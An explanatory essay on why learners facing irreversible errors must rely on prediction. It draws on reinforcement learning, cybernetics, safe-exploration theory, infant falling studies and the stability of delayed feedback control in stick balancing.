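# Why costly irreversible errors force learning systems to rely on prediction

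## Trial and error, feedback and prediction

Learning by trial and error means trying an action, observing the result, and acting differently next time if the result was bad. Children learn to walk this way, animals learn where to find food, and much of artificial intelligence (AI) uses the same method. It requires that the learner be able to try again after an error. An irreversible error is one after which the learner cannot return to the situation it was in before. Examples include a fatal fall, or a robot breaking its only arm with nobody around to repair it.

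People who study movement, machines and the mind have given similar answers to this problem. If a learner cannot safely learn from making an error, it has to predict the error using knowledge from another source. Parts of this argument are true almost by definition, while others could turn out to be false. A person stepping onto an icy pavement faces this problem on a small scale.

### The walker as a learner

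The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including how slippery the ground is, how fast the walker is moving and where their weight sits over their feet. An action is what the walker does in that state, such as taking a long stride or a short flat-footed one. A policy is the rule a learner uses to choose an action in each state. Taking short steps on anything shiny is a policy, even if the walker has never put it into words. Exploration means trying an action to find out what it does, such as risking one longer stride to see whether the shoe grips.

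Reinforcement learning is training in which a system tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow, where a reward is a number that scores the result. Suppose the walker scores each crossing out of ten and expects long strides to earn 8. One crossing ends in a bad slip and earns 2. The difference between the reward received and the reward expected, here −6, is the reward prediction error. Tanaka, Ishikawa and colleagues (2020), in *The Cerebro-Cerebellum as a Locus of Forward Model*, note that in reinforcement learning this difference drives the learning, and the reward by itself does not. A simple learning rule moves the expectation part of the way towards what happened:

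new expectation = old expectation + α × (reward received − old expectation)

With the learning rate α set to 0.5, the walker's expectation for long strides drops from 8 to 5. If the expectation for short steps is 6, the walker now takes short steps. The walker can use the rule without knowing why ice is slippery, which is a large part of its appeal. But the rule helps only if the walker crosses the ice again. If a fall killed the walker, the formula would still give a lower value for long strides, but the walker could not use it.

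### Feedback, feedforward and anticipation

Staying upright during a step is a separate problem from choosing which kind of step to take. Feedback control means acting on the measured difference between what is happening and what was wanted. When the foot slides and the body tilts, the senses detect the tilt and the muscles push against it. Control Global's *Using Feedforward Control To Deal With Disturbances*, an explainer for process engineers, describes feedback as a response to "the present consequence of the past disturbance" and gives the example of a man who takes off his jacket once he has started to sweat.

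Any case for prediction has to account for the strengths of feedback. The chemical engineering course slides *Feedforward and Ratio Control* list two. First, correction begins as soon as the controlled quantity leaves its target, whatever the cause. For example, the same balance reaction helps the walker on ice, on wet leaves, and after a shove from behind. Second, the controller needs very little knowledge of the process, so a mathematical model is useful but optional.

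Feedforward control means issuing commands prepared in advance, without correcting them by what the senses report during the movement. A walker who has begun to slip may fling out an arm and a leg in one ready-made burst. If nothing adjusts the burst while it runs, it is feedforward, even though a slip set it off. Anticipatory control is feedforward control that begins before the disturbance, because the learner expects the disturbance. The walker sees ice from the doorstep and shortens their stride before a shoe touches it. (Engineers in the process industries often use "feedforward" for a controller that measures the disturbance and acts before any deviation appears, which is closer to the walker on the doorstep than to the one flinging out an arm.)

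Ordinary movement often relies on prediction. Popa and Ebner (2019), in *Cerebellum, Predictions and Errors*, review saccades, the quick jumps of the eyes from one point to another. Neither vision nor the position sense supplies feedback during the jump, yet the nervous system compensates for variations in the eye's speed and the eye lands accurately. The compensation must therefore come from a prediction of what the motor command will do. People also tighten their grip on an object in anticipation of a predictable load on the arm.

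What makes such commands possible is a predictive model: anything inside or available to a learner that says what an action will lead to. Neuroscientists call it a forward model and AI researchers call it a world model. In the version that Tanaka and colleagues describe, the brain combines its current estimate of the body's state with a copy of the outgoing motor command and computes the state that will follow:

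predicted next state = f(estimated current state, motor command)

Here f stands for whatever the learner knows about how bodies and surfaces behave. The definition of a predictive model is deliberately broad, so it includes a neighbour's warning to the walker that the steps are frozen.

Much of the evidence that people have forward models of their own bodies concerns the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. Tanaka and colleagues cite work on people born without a cerebellum. When these people drop a ball from one hand into the other, the muscles of the catching hand do not tense in advance the way other people's do. In healthy volunteers, magnetic pulses to the cerebellum during a reach sent the hand off target. These results fit the idea of a forward model well, though they do not show how the cerebellum computes the prediction.

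A predictive model usually works alongside feedback. In one influential theory of movement, which Tanaka and colleagues adopt, the brain estimates the body's state by averaging the model's prediction with feedback from the senses, giving more weight to the more accurate of the two. Suppose the model predicts that the walker is leaning forward by 5 degrees, the senses indicate 9 degrees, and the sensory estimate has three times the variance of the prediction. The senses then get a weight of one quarter, so the best estimate is 6 degrees. If the model were poor, the senses would get more weight.

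### Correcting a step and learning for the next one

Correcting an error and learning from it happen on different timescales. A walker whose foot slides tries to correct the error within that step, while learning changes how the walker moves on later attempts. According to Popa and Ebner, the nervous system uses the sensory prediction error for both. This is the difference between the forward model's prediction and the sensory feedback that follows.

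An experiment by Mazzoni and Krakauer, which both reviews describe, separates this signal from ordinary failure. Participants reached towards a target while watching a cursor, and the experimenters rotated the cursor's path away from the direction of the hand. They then told participants to aim at a neighbouring target, so that the rotation would carry the cursor to the correct one. This worked at once, but over the following trials the participants got steadily worse. Although they were hitting the target, the cursor was not going where they aimed, and this mismatch with the prediction kept driving an automatic adaptation that they did not need. Popa and Ebner add that patients with damage to the cerebellum, given the same kind of instruction, did not get steadily worse.

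The result matters for irreversible errors because it means a learner can learn from a surprise without failing at anything. A walker whose shoe slides two centimetres further than expected learns something about the ice, with almost no harm done. Whether such mild surprises come before the harmful ones depends on the situation.

Feedback can fail within a single attempt or across repeated attempts, and fixing one failure may not fix the other. A walker on a padded practice rink may fall every time because the muscles respond too late, yet still improve from day to day because the falls do no damage. Faster reflexes would help there but not on a thawing pond, where the walker's balance corrections may work perfectly at every step and the first clear sign that the ice is too thin is falling through it. To avoid that fall, the walker has to know before setting out that the ice is too thin.

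### Trying the action in a model first

In the best-known early account of a predictive model, *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that thinking works like the mechanical calculators of the day. A thinker translates outside events into symbols, derives other symbols from them, and translates the result back into events. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, looks nothing like the sea, but it reproduces the height of the tide by combining oscillations in the same way. Craik suggested that an organism whose head contained a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives and react to future situations before they arise. Even an animal's more limited thinking can represent danger in advance, which leads to "avoidance instead of repeated bitter experience".

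Craik favoured models mostly for their economy. Shipbuilders tested a model of the liner Queen Mary in a tank because a model is cheaper and more convenient than a ship. The argument about irreversible errors goes further, since some actions can't be tried at full scale because the learner could not recover from a failure. Craik offered his proposal as a hypothesis and called the physiological evidence of the time scanty. He also recognised that a working model is an analogy and, because it differs from the thing it imitates, is "bound somewhere to break down".

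The cyberneticist Ross Ashby worked out what a controller cannot do without the kind of model Craik described. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, starts from "essential variables", the quantities that an organism must keep within limits to survive. A regulator acts to keep them there despite disturbances. A mouse can react to the threat of an approaching cat and may reach its hole before the claws strike. The thermostat of a water bath cannot react in advance, because when someone lowers a cold flask into the bath, the thermostat receives no information about the flask until the water starts to cool.

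Ashby calls this second arrangement regulation by error and argues that it can never be perfect. The regulator gets information about a disturbance only through the variable it is meant to hold steady, so the better it holds that variable steady, the less information it gets. If it succeeded completely, it would get none. This usually does little harm, because errors vary in size and the small ones provide the information needed to prevent large ones. An animal, for example, becomes mildly thirsty and goes to find water long before it would die of thirst.

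This works only when small errors come before large ones. If every state is either normal or lethal, any departure from normal is lethal. Ashby was writing about regulation, but the same reasoning applies to learning between attempts. A walker can learn from small slips on a pavement that gradually gets slicker, but has no such chance if the first patch of ice is at the top of a stone staircase. The danger of trial and error therefore depends on whether smaller errors come before the worst outcome, as well as on how bad that outcome is.

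Ashby describes remedies besides prediction, such as getting information to a regulator faster or earlier. Nerve fibres develop insulating sheaths that speed up their signals, and a sense of smell lets an animal prepare its response before bodily contact. A mouse that runs from the smell of a cat needs only a very simple model, but it does need some link between the smell and the danger, and it cannot have learned that link from a fatal attack.

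In *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1968) argues that knowledge grows when someone meets a problem, proposes a tentative theory, and removes its errors by criticism or experiment, which leads to new problems. A believer, "whether animal or man", perishes with a false belief, whereas scientists try to let their false theories "die in their stead". Popper thought only language made this possible, because it puts a theory outside the body, where others can criticize it.

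In Craik's account the learner tests actions in imagination, while in Popper's it tests the model itself. Craik's walker imagines crossing the frozen pond and decides against it. Popper's walker treats "the ice will hold" as a claim that may be wrong and looks for a low-risk way to refute it, perhaps by drilling a hole near the bank. If a learner only imagines its actions, its safety depends on how accurate its model is. Testing the model still requires a real-world trial, but the learner can choose a place where a bad result does little harm.

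### The argument in five premises

1. **Trial and error learns from errors.** It learns from pleasant surprises too, so the claim needs a narrower reading. To find out by trial alone that an action is harmful, a learner has to suffer the harm or some warning on the way to it.

2. **Some errors end learning or cost more than it is worth.** Death is one such error. So is falling into a trap, meaning a state, or set of states, that the learner cannot leave and in which it can no longer reach its goal. The premise also covers errors that the learner would survive but would never rationally buy as a lesson.

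3. **The learner must avoid such errors before it experiences them.** This follows from the second premise only for a learner that has to survive as an individual. Natural selection "learns" from deaths all the time, because other members of the species carry on, and a company with a thousand cheap robots can afford to lose a few. For a single walker, or a single system in charge of something irreplaceable, the premise holds. AI researchers call the resulting task safe exploration: trying new actions to learn from them without breaking a safety limit at any time during learning.

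4. **Avoiding them takes a prediction drawn from other knowledge.** The knowledge might come from inheritance, from instruction, from physics, or from smaller errors that resemble the large one. This is the premise most open to dispute. A walker who holds the handrail, or who asks a neighbour about the steps, may seem to manage without predicting anything. Someone who defends the premise will answer that the walker has still predicted that the rail will hold or that the neighbour knows. If every precaution counts as a prediction, though, the premise becomes trivially true and gives no guidance on what kind of model a learner needs.

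5. **The prediction must be good enough, and its own errors are a new source of harm.** A walker with no idea about the pavement goes carefully, while one who trusts a wrong forecast strides out. Engineers commonly respond with a safety margin, which is extra force, distance or caution beyond what the prediction says is enough. Craik mentions one in passing, the factor of safety in the design of a bridge. A margin protects against a prediction that is somewhat wrong, but its size also rests on a judgement about how wrong the prediction could be.

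## When an error is too costly to learn from

The argument's second premise covers death, traps and lessons learned through ruinous losses. A learner can sometimes withstand one of these but not another, so the terms need more exact definitions.

### Irreversible, costly and fatal

An error can be very costly without being irreversible. A walker who breaks a leg can't walk the next morning, but after three months they are more or less back where they started, so the error was recoverable. A walker whose ankle never heals properly has made an irreversible error, even if they still get to work every day. (What the walker has learned does not count as part of the situation. If it did, every lesson would be irreversible, because nobody can go back to not knowing that ice is slippery.)

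The bad ankle is also a trap if it permanently prevents the walker from reaching their goal. It probably does for a professional dancer but not for an accountant.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines a trap as a state that forces regret to grow in proportion to time. Regret is the gap between the reward a learner collects and the reward the best policy would have collected. Suppose a healthy walker earns 1 point a day. If the walker breaks a leg that takes 90 days to heal, they lose 90 points, and the total loss is still 90 ten years later. If they instead injure an ankle and lose a tenth of a point every day from then on, they have lost only 9 points after 90 days, but 365 after ten years, and the loss keeps growing. By this definition, the ankle injury is a trap for anyone whose goal is the highest possible long-run score.

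In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) ask instead whether later success can make up for the error. They point out that a self-driving car cannot compensate for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. Errors that can be compensated for can usually also be undone, but not always. For example, someone who burns a banknote can't get that note back but can earn another.

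Whether an error is fatal also depends on who is learning. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points for each delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but goes through a crowd, with a 1% chance on each trip that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages 0.99 × 90, or about 89 points a trip, and the safe route earns 80. Yet a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually.

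The figure of 89 holds only if every trip starts with a working robot. A single robot's expected total after n trips is 8,910 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ) on the direct route and 80n on the safe one, so the safe route has the higher total from the 23rd trip onward. If a company can replace a lost robot for C points, each direct trip is worth 89.1 − 0.01C on average, which is more than 80 as long as C is below 910.

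A population can learn from such deaths only if somebody records what happened and passes it on, and if the deaths don't all happen at once. If a thousand robots with the same software set out across the same thawing lake on the same morning, they will all make the same error before any of them can learn from another's loss.

### Worlds with and without traps

Researchers in reinforcement learning often call a world without traps "ergodic". Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, an early and influential paper on the subject, define the term like this:

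for every pair of states s and s′, some policy reaches s′ from s with probability 1

In an ergodic world, a learner can eventually get from any state to any other, so "any mistake can be forgiven eventually", as Moldovan and Abbeel put it. Many exploration algorithms favour states that the learner has rarely visited, which is sensible if the worst a visit can do is waste time. Moldovan and Abbeel complained that researchers presented ergodicity as a harmless technical assumption when it rarely holds in practice, since most physical systems would break before they had explored much. A robot helicopter, for example, cannot recover on its own from a crash. People seem to understand this risk without being experts. A novice with a model helicopter lifts it barely off the ground and puts it straight back down, and skiers avoid a slope into a valley that has no lift out.

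Moldovan and Abbeel proposed that a learner should use only policies that would let it return home, with at least a chosen probability, if recalled at any moment. They tested this on a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of no more than 5. An ordinary exploration algorithm soon got stuck in a crater and scored 3,214 on a measure of how much uncertainty about the terrain the rover had removed. When the rover had to keep a 98% chance of getting home, it scored 7,680, and at 70% it scored 35,975. When its return had to be certain, it could not explore at all. These figures come from a single simulated area, so the exact trade-off may not carry over, but they illustrate that traps are bad for learning as well as for safety, because a stuck rover stops gathering information.

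Another of their examples complicates the definition of "irreversible". A walker in fog on a frozen lake knows that exactly one of two routes back will hold, but has no idea which. A way back exists, so in one sense the trip out was reversible, but the walker has only a 50% chance of getting home. For a learner choosing what to do, an action is reversible only if the learner knows enough at the time to pick a policy that leads back.

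Baumann and colleagues quote a stricter textbook definition of "ergodic": under every fixed policy, the learner must eventually visit every part of the world. Two rooms joined by an open door fail that test, because a learner whose policy is to stay put never leaves the first room. They pass Moldovan and Abbeel's test, which is the relevant one here, because the learner could walk through the door.

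Theorists who do not assume that traps are absent often assume resets. As Kosoy describes, the learner's life then consists of episodes that each start from the beginning, like a video game. Theorists can also compare the learner only with the best it could do from its current position. By this standard, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a learner in a trap "is (finally) acting optimally", because nothing it could do there would be better. A guarantee of this kind therefore does not ensure that the learner will stay out of traps.

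### How small risks add up

If each trial carries the same independent chance p of ruin, then

probability of surviving n trials = (1 − p)ⁿ

| Risk of ruin per trial | Survive 100 trials | Survive 1,000 trials | Survive 10,000 trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If each trial carries a 1% risk of a fatal error, about half of all learners will be lost after 69 trials. Trial and error often takes thousands of attempts, so even a small risk per attempt can make it unusable.

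A learner will also find it very hard to establish by trial that a risk is small enough. To have a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 trials, it needs a risk of about 1 in 100,000 per trial. To confirm this from its own record with the usual 95% confidence, it would need about 300,000 trials without a disaster, since a risk of 1 in 100,000 would still produce a clean record of that length about 5% of the time. A learner that has survived 100 trials can conclude from that record only that the risk per trial is probably below 3%.

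The formula assumes that each crossing carries a new, independent 1% risk. But "a 1% chance that the ice breaks" could also mean that the walker is 99% sure this ice is thick enough to hold anyone all winter. In that case, the first crossing shows whether the ice is safe, and the chance of surviving 1,000 crossings is still 99%. Most real risks are probably a mixture of the two.

Learning can also reduce the risk as the trials go on, but it has to do so quickly. If the risk of ruin on trial k is 1% divided by k², a learner has about a 98% chance of surviving forever. If it is 1% divided by k, the risks add up without limit and ruin is eventually certain, although 93% of learners would survive the first 1,000 trials.

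A series of losses that each look recoverable can also cause ruin. Baumann and colleagues discuss a gambler who stakes everything on repeated tosses of a fair coin, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. The average gain is 5% a round. If the gambler starts with 100 points, the four equally likely results after two rounds are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their average is above 110, but three of the four are losses. One head and one tail together multiply the stake by 0.9, so a typical gambler has about half a point left after 100 rounds. When a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm was trained on a version of this game that let it choose how much to stake, it learned a losing policy.

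### Two worlds that look the same

All of this arithmetic assumes that the risk is known. A learner usually doesn't know the risk of an action it has never tried, and the two-worlds argument is about what such a learner can achieve.

Suppose a walker lives beside a frozen lake and earns half a point a day by staying on the shore. In the first world, the ice holds if the walker crosses, and the walker earns 1 point a day forever on the far side. In the second world, the ice breaks if the walker tries to cross, and the walker never earns anything again. Everything the walker can observe from the shore is the same in both worlds.

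1. Until the walker steps onto the ice, every observation is exactly as likely in one world as in the other.
2. A policy can respond only to what the walker has observed. The probability that the walker ever crosses, q, is therefore the same in both worlds.
3. In the first world, staying on the shore for ever costs half a point a day compared with the best policy, so the expected long-run regret is (1 − q)/2 a day. In the second world, crossing costs half a point a day, so it is q/2.
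4. These two numbers add up to one half. Whatever the policy, at least one of them is a quarter of a point a day or more.

At a quarter of a point every day, the total loss grows in proportion to time, which is Kosoy's criterion for a trap. So no policy can guarantee good results in both worlds. The proof covers every policy, including tossing a coin, waiting a year or collecting more data from the shore.

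Kosoy gives an even simpler version. In one world, action a gives a reward of 1 per step forever, while action b leads to a state that gives 0 forever. In the other world, the two actions are swapped. The learner has no safe option, and the unavoidable loss in the worse world rises to half a point per step. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits a construction of this kind to Hutter in 2005, and Plaut and colleagues call it the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Kosoy concludes that the difficulty "clearly cannot be overcome without using prior knowledge".

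### Do safe observations really tell the learner nothing?

The proof is valid, so the only way to escape its conclusion is to reject one of its assumptions. The most doubtful is the first step. Real ice has a colour and a sound, and a walker can drill a hole near the bank. The simulated Mars rover could measure the height of ground it had not yet driven on, and the beliefs it used were correlated, meaning that evidence about one action could change its estimate for another. Moldovan and Abbeel regard this as essential: being able to learn about an action before trying it is "critical for safety". Plaut and colleagues make a similar assumption, which they call local generalization. What the learner knows about one state carries over to similar states, less reliably as the similarity decreases. (Methods that explore outwards from known safe ground, such as the one in *Safe Exploration in Finite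 Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), also need some assumption of this sort.)

A defender of the argument can reasonably reply that everything the walker has seen from the shore, including the drilled hole, is consistent with a warm spring having thinned the ice in the middle of the lake. Those observations are evidence about the middle only if the walker already believes that ice in one place tends to be like ice in another, and the walker did not get that belief from crossing this lake.

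A learner can use safe observations to distinguish a world where the ice will hold from one where it won't, but only if it brings some outside knowledge to them. The observations do reduce how much outside knowledge it needs. With a drill and a quite general belief about how ice varies, a walker might not need to be told in advance whether this particular lake will hold.

The argument also requires the learner to do well in both worlds, however unlikely one of them is. A learner that assigns probabilities to the worlds can settle for doing well on average. If the walker thinks the first world has probability w, crossing is worth w points a day and staying is worth half a point, so the walker should cross only if w is above one half. Cohen and colleagues report that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but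 it bothered him that he might be giving up something enormous. He relied on beliefs that he had not learned by jumping, and most people would say he decided correctly.

Those beliefs may be wrong. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes a "dogmatic prior", a starting belief that any departure from one particular policy will very probably lead to zero reward forever. A learner with this belief follows the policy, however bad it is, and nothing it observes weakens the belief, because while it follows the policy it would observe the same things whether or not the belief were true. A groundless fear can therefore last a lifetime, while a learner with groundless confidence discovers its error on the first attempt, which may be fatal.

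The size of the stakes matters too. Suppose the shore yields s points a day instead of one half. The lowest daily regret that any policy can guarantee across both worlds is then s × (1 − s). This is 0.25 points at s = 0.5 but less than 0.05 at s = 0.95, where never crossing does almost as well. A learner with a good safe routine loses little by leaving a dangerous possibility unexplored. The dilemma is serious only when the safe routine is poor and the possible gain is large and lasting.

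Finally, the argument assumes that the walker is alone. Someone who has crossed before could tell the two worlds apart immediately. Plaut and colleagues list outside help as one of three ways to avoid the problem, along with prior knowledge and the assumption that all errors are recoverable. Formal results on when a learner should ask for help or abstain build on this. But advice is still knowledge that comes from outside the learner's own experience.

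Cohen and colleagues extend the analysis from two worlds to every world whose behaviour a computer could calculate. They consider a learner guaranteed, in any of these worlds, to eventually approach the best performance still possible from its current situation. They also assume that the true world does not offer near-perfect reward for ever. They prove that, with probability 1, such a learner will either be destroyed or become "incapacitated", meaning that it loses any real ability to bring about its own destruction.

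For any action the learner might take, the proof uses a possible world that looks like the real one until the learner takes that action one more time, and then gives the maximum reward forever. The guarantee must hold in that world too, so the learner can never permanently stop trying any experiment. If a dangerous experiment stays available and each attempt carries at least some fixed chance ε of destruction, the probability of surviving k attempts is at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which shrinks towards zero as k grows.

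Cohen and colleagues conclude from this that the problem of safe exploration is fundamental and won't go away as AI advances. But the guarantee that the theorem rules out is extremely demanding, since it covers even worlds in which the hundredth jump off a roof leads to paradise. The theorem doesn't apply to a learner that is willing to dismiss such worlds. Cohen and colleagues discuss an idealised learner that may at some point decide further exploration isn't worth the risk, and they call this reasonable.

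### When falling is cheap

Most errors do far less harm than falling through the ice. Infants learning to walk fall all the time, usually with little harm. In *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, Adolph and colleagues (2012) recorded children aged 12 to 19 months during free play and counted an average of 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. The infants fell less as they gained experience. If each fall had carried a 1% risk of death, about half of them would have died within about four hours of play.

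*Walking and falling* (Ossmy, Han and colleagues, 2024) builds on Han and Adolph's video study of 563 falls by 138 infants. The infants fussed after only 4% of the falls, their caregivers showed concern after 8%, and play usually resumed within seconds. The infants also didn't start to avoid the places and objects involved in their falls. Much of the explanation is physical. An infant is short, light and slow, so a fall involves one-eighteenth of the energy it would at adult size and speed. Infants also bend their knees, grab furniture and land mostly on their hands and bottoms.

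Serious falls do happen, mostly from balconies and down stairs. According to Ossmy and colleagues, 3% of infants need medical attention after a fall, and 0.0003% die. An infant learns very little about balconies from thousands of harmless tumbles on a carpet. Infants' errors are therefore usually harmless partly because adults foresee falls that infants can't, and shut the stair gate.

Ossmy and colleagues wanted to know whether errors that do little harm help learning. Nobody can test this by making real infants' falls more painful, so they used a simulated two-legged robot 57 cm tall. They took the paths of 75 infants moving around a playroom, sorted them into five groups and joined them into five one-hour training paths. The robot could already walk very slowly. During training it adjusted 24 settings, such as step size and how high to lift its feet, to maximize a reward that rose with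 distance covered towards each destination and dropped when it fell.

The penalty for a fall was 0, 2.5, 5, 10 or 500 points, with 5 being the standard value in earlier work. After training, each robot walked for an hour on either the path it had trained on or one of the other four. There were 100 runs for each combination of five training paths, five penalties and five test paths, or 12,500 simulations in total. Robots trained with no penalty walked farthest and improved most, while those trained with the 500-point penalty did worst on both measures. The advantage of lower penalties was generally larger on unfamiliar paths.

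The effect is real but small. The published statistics imply that the penalty accounted for only about 1.4% of the variation in how far the robots walked on their own paths. Even with zero penalty, a fall interrupted the robot's walking, so it reached its destination later and earned less. The robots therefore always had a reason to stay upright, and the experiment varied only the extra punishment. No fall damaged a robot, so the results apply to errors that a learner can recover from.

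### Punishing errors more

Raising the penalty for a dangerous error is a natural response, but it may not change the learner's next decision. The walker on the icy pavement again starts with expectations of 8 points for long strides and 6 for short ones, and uses the same learning rule. If a fall scores −5, the expectation for long strides drops to 1.5. If it scores −500, the expectation drops to −246. The walker switches to short steps in both cases.

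The size of the penalty does affect what happens afterwards. Suppose the fall was a fluke and long strides are normally worth 8. After the milder penalty, two good crossings with long strides bring the expectation back above 6. After the harsh one, it takes seven, and the walker has little reason to try even the first. Ossmy and colleagues explain their results in a similar way, arguing that a high penalty leads the robot to avoid certain movements, while a low one keeps an infant willing to practise.

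Learners shouldn't ignore all their errors, though. In *Pitfall or pratfall?*, Han, Cole and colleagues (2023) repeatedly encouraged infants between 10.5 and 15 months old to cross a foam pit that made them fall. Some infants learned to avoid falling into it. Others kept going in, although changes in their behaviour showed that they too had learned something at every session. Only those who avoided the pit got better at learning from one session to the next and carried some of what they had learned from crawling over to walking. The groups were based on the infants' own behaviour, so the study can't show that avoiding the pit caused the better learning. A foam pit is a visible hazard that stays in one place, whereas an ordinary toddler's fall usually comes from weak legs or from tripping over their own feet. An infant loses almost nothing by avoiding the pit, but would have to give up walking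 to avoid every movement that has ever ended in a fall.

A walker who dies falling through ice cannot learn from the penalty, however large it is. A large penalty can help a learner that has a predictive model, because the learner can apply it to a fall that has not happened yet. Suppose the walker gains 2 points by crossing the ice and loses 50 by falling through. The walker should then turn back if the predicted risk is above about 4%. If the walker loses 500 points by falling through, the limit drops to 0.4%. A walker who predicts no risk will cross in both cases.

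## Why feedback can arrive too late

A walker crossing ice has to correct each slip while it is happening to stay upright, but the correction always lags behind the slip. This lag is called the sensorimotor delay, the time from a disturbance to the first muscle force that responds to it. During that time, a sense organ detects the slip, signals travel along the nerves and across the junctions between them, and a muscle builds up force. Mohamed Thangal, More and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of sensorimotor delays and muscle force capacity limits on the performance*, put the delay at about 31 milliseconds (ms) for a simple reflex in a 1 kg mammal. Their formula gives about 185 ms for a 5-tonne elephant, whose nerves are much longer. People balancing a stick by eye need around 230 ms to respond.

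### Too strong or too slow

A delay does more harm than simply postponing the correction. Suppose the water in a shower is 10 degrees too hot. Once a second the bather turns the tap, changing the temperature by a fixed fraction k of the error. But the bather feels the water as it was one second ago, so

new error = current error − k × (error one second ago)

| k | Start | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s |
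| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ¼ | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| ½ | 10 | 5 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −1.3 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1½ | 10 | −5 | −20 | −12.5 | 17.5 | 36.3 |

Without the delay, k = 1 would be ideal, because it would remove the whole error in one second. With the delay, the water reaches the right temperature after one second, but the bather still feels the old heat and turns the tap again. The temperature then swings forever between 10 degrees too hot and 10 degrees too cold. If k is larger than 1, the swings grow.

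The simplest way for the bather to avoid instability is to make weaker corrections, but this slows the response. At k = ½, the water temperature overshoots the target and then settles. The strongest correction that never overshoots is k = ¼, and it takes six seconds to bring the water within a degree of the target.

Unlike a shower, which stays at whatever temperature the bather leaves it, a tilted stick or person keeps falling. A correction that is too weak won't stop the fall, and one that is too strong will overshoot. If the feedback delay is long enough, no correction strength avoids both problems.

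### The shortest stick that feedback can balance

We can calculate exactly where that happens for a uniform stick pivoted at its base. The derivation here follows *Virtual stick balancing* (Kovacs, Milton and Insperger, 2019), which cites *Delay effects in the human sensory system during balancing* (Stepan, 2009) for the limit.

1. The stick has mass m and length L, and leans at a small angle φ from the vertical. Gravity exerts a torque of about mg(L/2)φ, and the stick's moment of inertia, which is its resistance to being turned about its base, is mL²/3. Dividing one by the other gives an angular acceleration of aφ, where a = 3g/(2L). A shorter stick has a larger a, so it falls faster.

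2. The balancer pushes back in proportion to the stick's angle and angular speed, but as they were T seconds ago:

   φ″(t) = aφ(t) − pφ(t − T) − dφ′(t − T)

   The numbers p and d set how strongly the balancer responds to the angle and to the speed.

3. The possible motions of the stick are combinations of terms of the form e^(λt). Substituting one of these into the equation gives

   λ² − a + (p + dλ)e^(−λT) = 0

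λ is generally a complex number whose real part describes growth or decay and whose imaginary part describes oscillation. The stick stays up only if every solution λ has a negative real part. If p and d change gradually, the stick can switch between stable and unstable only where some λ has a real part of zero.

4. One such case is λ = 0, which gives p = a. If p is any smaller, the correction is weaker than gravity and the stick topples to one side.

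5. The other case is λ = iω, an oscillation that neither grows nor shrinks. Separating the real and imaginary parts gives

   p = (a + ω²) cos ωT

   d = ((a + ω²)/ω) sin ωT

As ω increases from zero, these two formulas trace a curve on a graph of d against p, starting at p = a, d = aT. Outside this curve, each overshoot is larger than the last.

6. The workable settings lie between the line p = a and the curve. There are some only if the curve bulges out to the side where p is greater than a. For small ω, cos ωT is about 1 − ω²T²/2, so p is about a + ω²(1 − aT²/2). The curve therefore bulges the right way only if aT² is less than 2. (If it isn't, larger values of ω don't open up any workable settings either.)

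7. Replacing a with 3g/(2L) turns this condition into

   L > 3gT²/4

With a delay of 0.23 seconds, the shortest stick a person can balance is 39 cm long. This limit grows with the square of the delay, so someone with half the delay could balance a stick of just under 10 cm. A 39 cm stick that starts to fall from rest more than doubles its tilt in the 0.23 seconds before the first correction begins, while a 1 m stick increases its tilt by only about 40%.

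On a moving cart the limit becomes 3gT²/c, where c depends on the cart's weight relative to the stick's. Insperger and Milton (2017), in *Stick balancing with feedback delay, sensory dead zone, acceleration and jerk limitation*, give c as 4 for a heavy cart, so the limit is again 39 cm. For a very light cart c is 1 and the limit is 156 cm, because the tipping stick pushes its base sideways and falls faster. They calculate that a human arm behaves like a cart of about 1.2 kg. The sticks in question weigh only 5 to 22 grams, so the arm counts as a heavy cart and the 39 cm figure is about right for balancing on a fingertip.

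Kovacs and colleagues tested the formula on 27 novices, who used a computer mouse to balance a simulated stick on a screen. The novices' own delay averaged 270 ms, and the equipment added another 122 ms. The experimenters then added up to 300 ms more, which raises the theoretical limit from about 1.1 m to 3.5 m. For 21 of the novices, the length of the shortest stick they could balance was closely proportional to the square of the delay. For all 27, that length was greater than the theoretical minimum, as expected, because the formula assumes perfect feedback. A 10% error in how strongly the balancer responds to the angle more than doubles the length of the shortest stick that delayed feedback is guaranteed to balance.

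### Filling in the delay with a prediction

The bather in the shower makes a silly mistake, which is to forget having just turned the tap. A Smith predictor, named after the engineer Otto Smith, is a feedback controller that avoids this mistake. It works as follows:

1. Each time the controller issues a command, it also sends a copy to a model of the process. The model calculates the result without any delay.
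2. The controller acts on the calculated result, without waiting for the sensors.
3. It stores the calculation until the sensor reading for that same moment arrives, and compares the two.
4. Any difference must come from a disturbance or from an error in the model. The controller adds the difference to its current prediction.

A bather who does this can safely use k = 1. After one second the water still feels 10 degrees too hot, but the bather remembers turning the tap by 10 degrees, predicts that the error is now zero, and leaves the tap alone. The correction takes one second instead of six.

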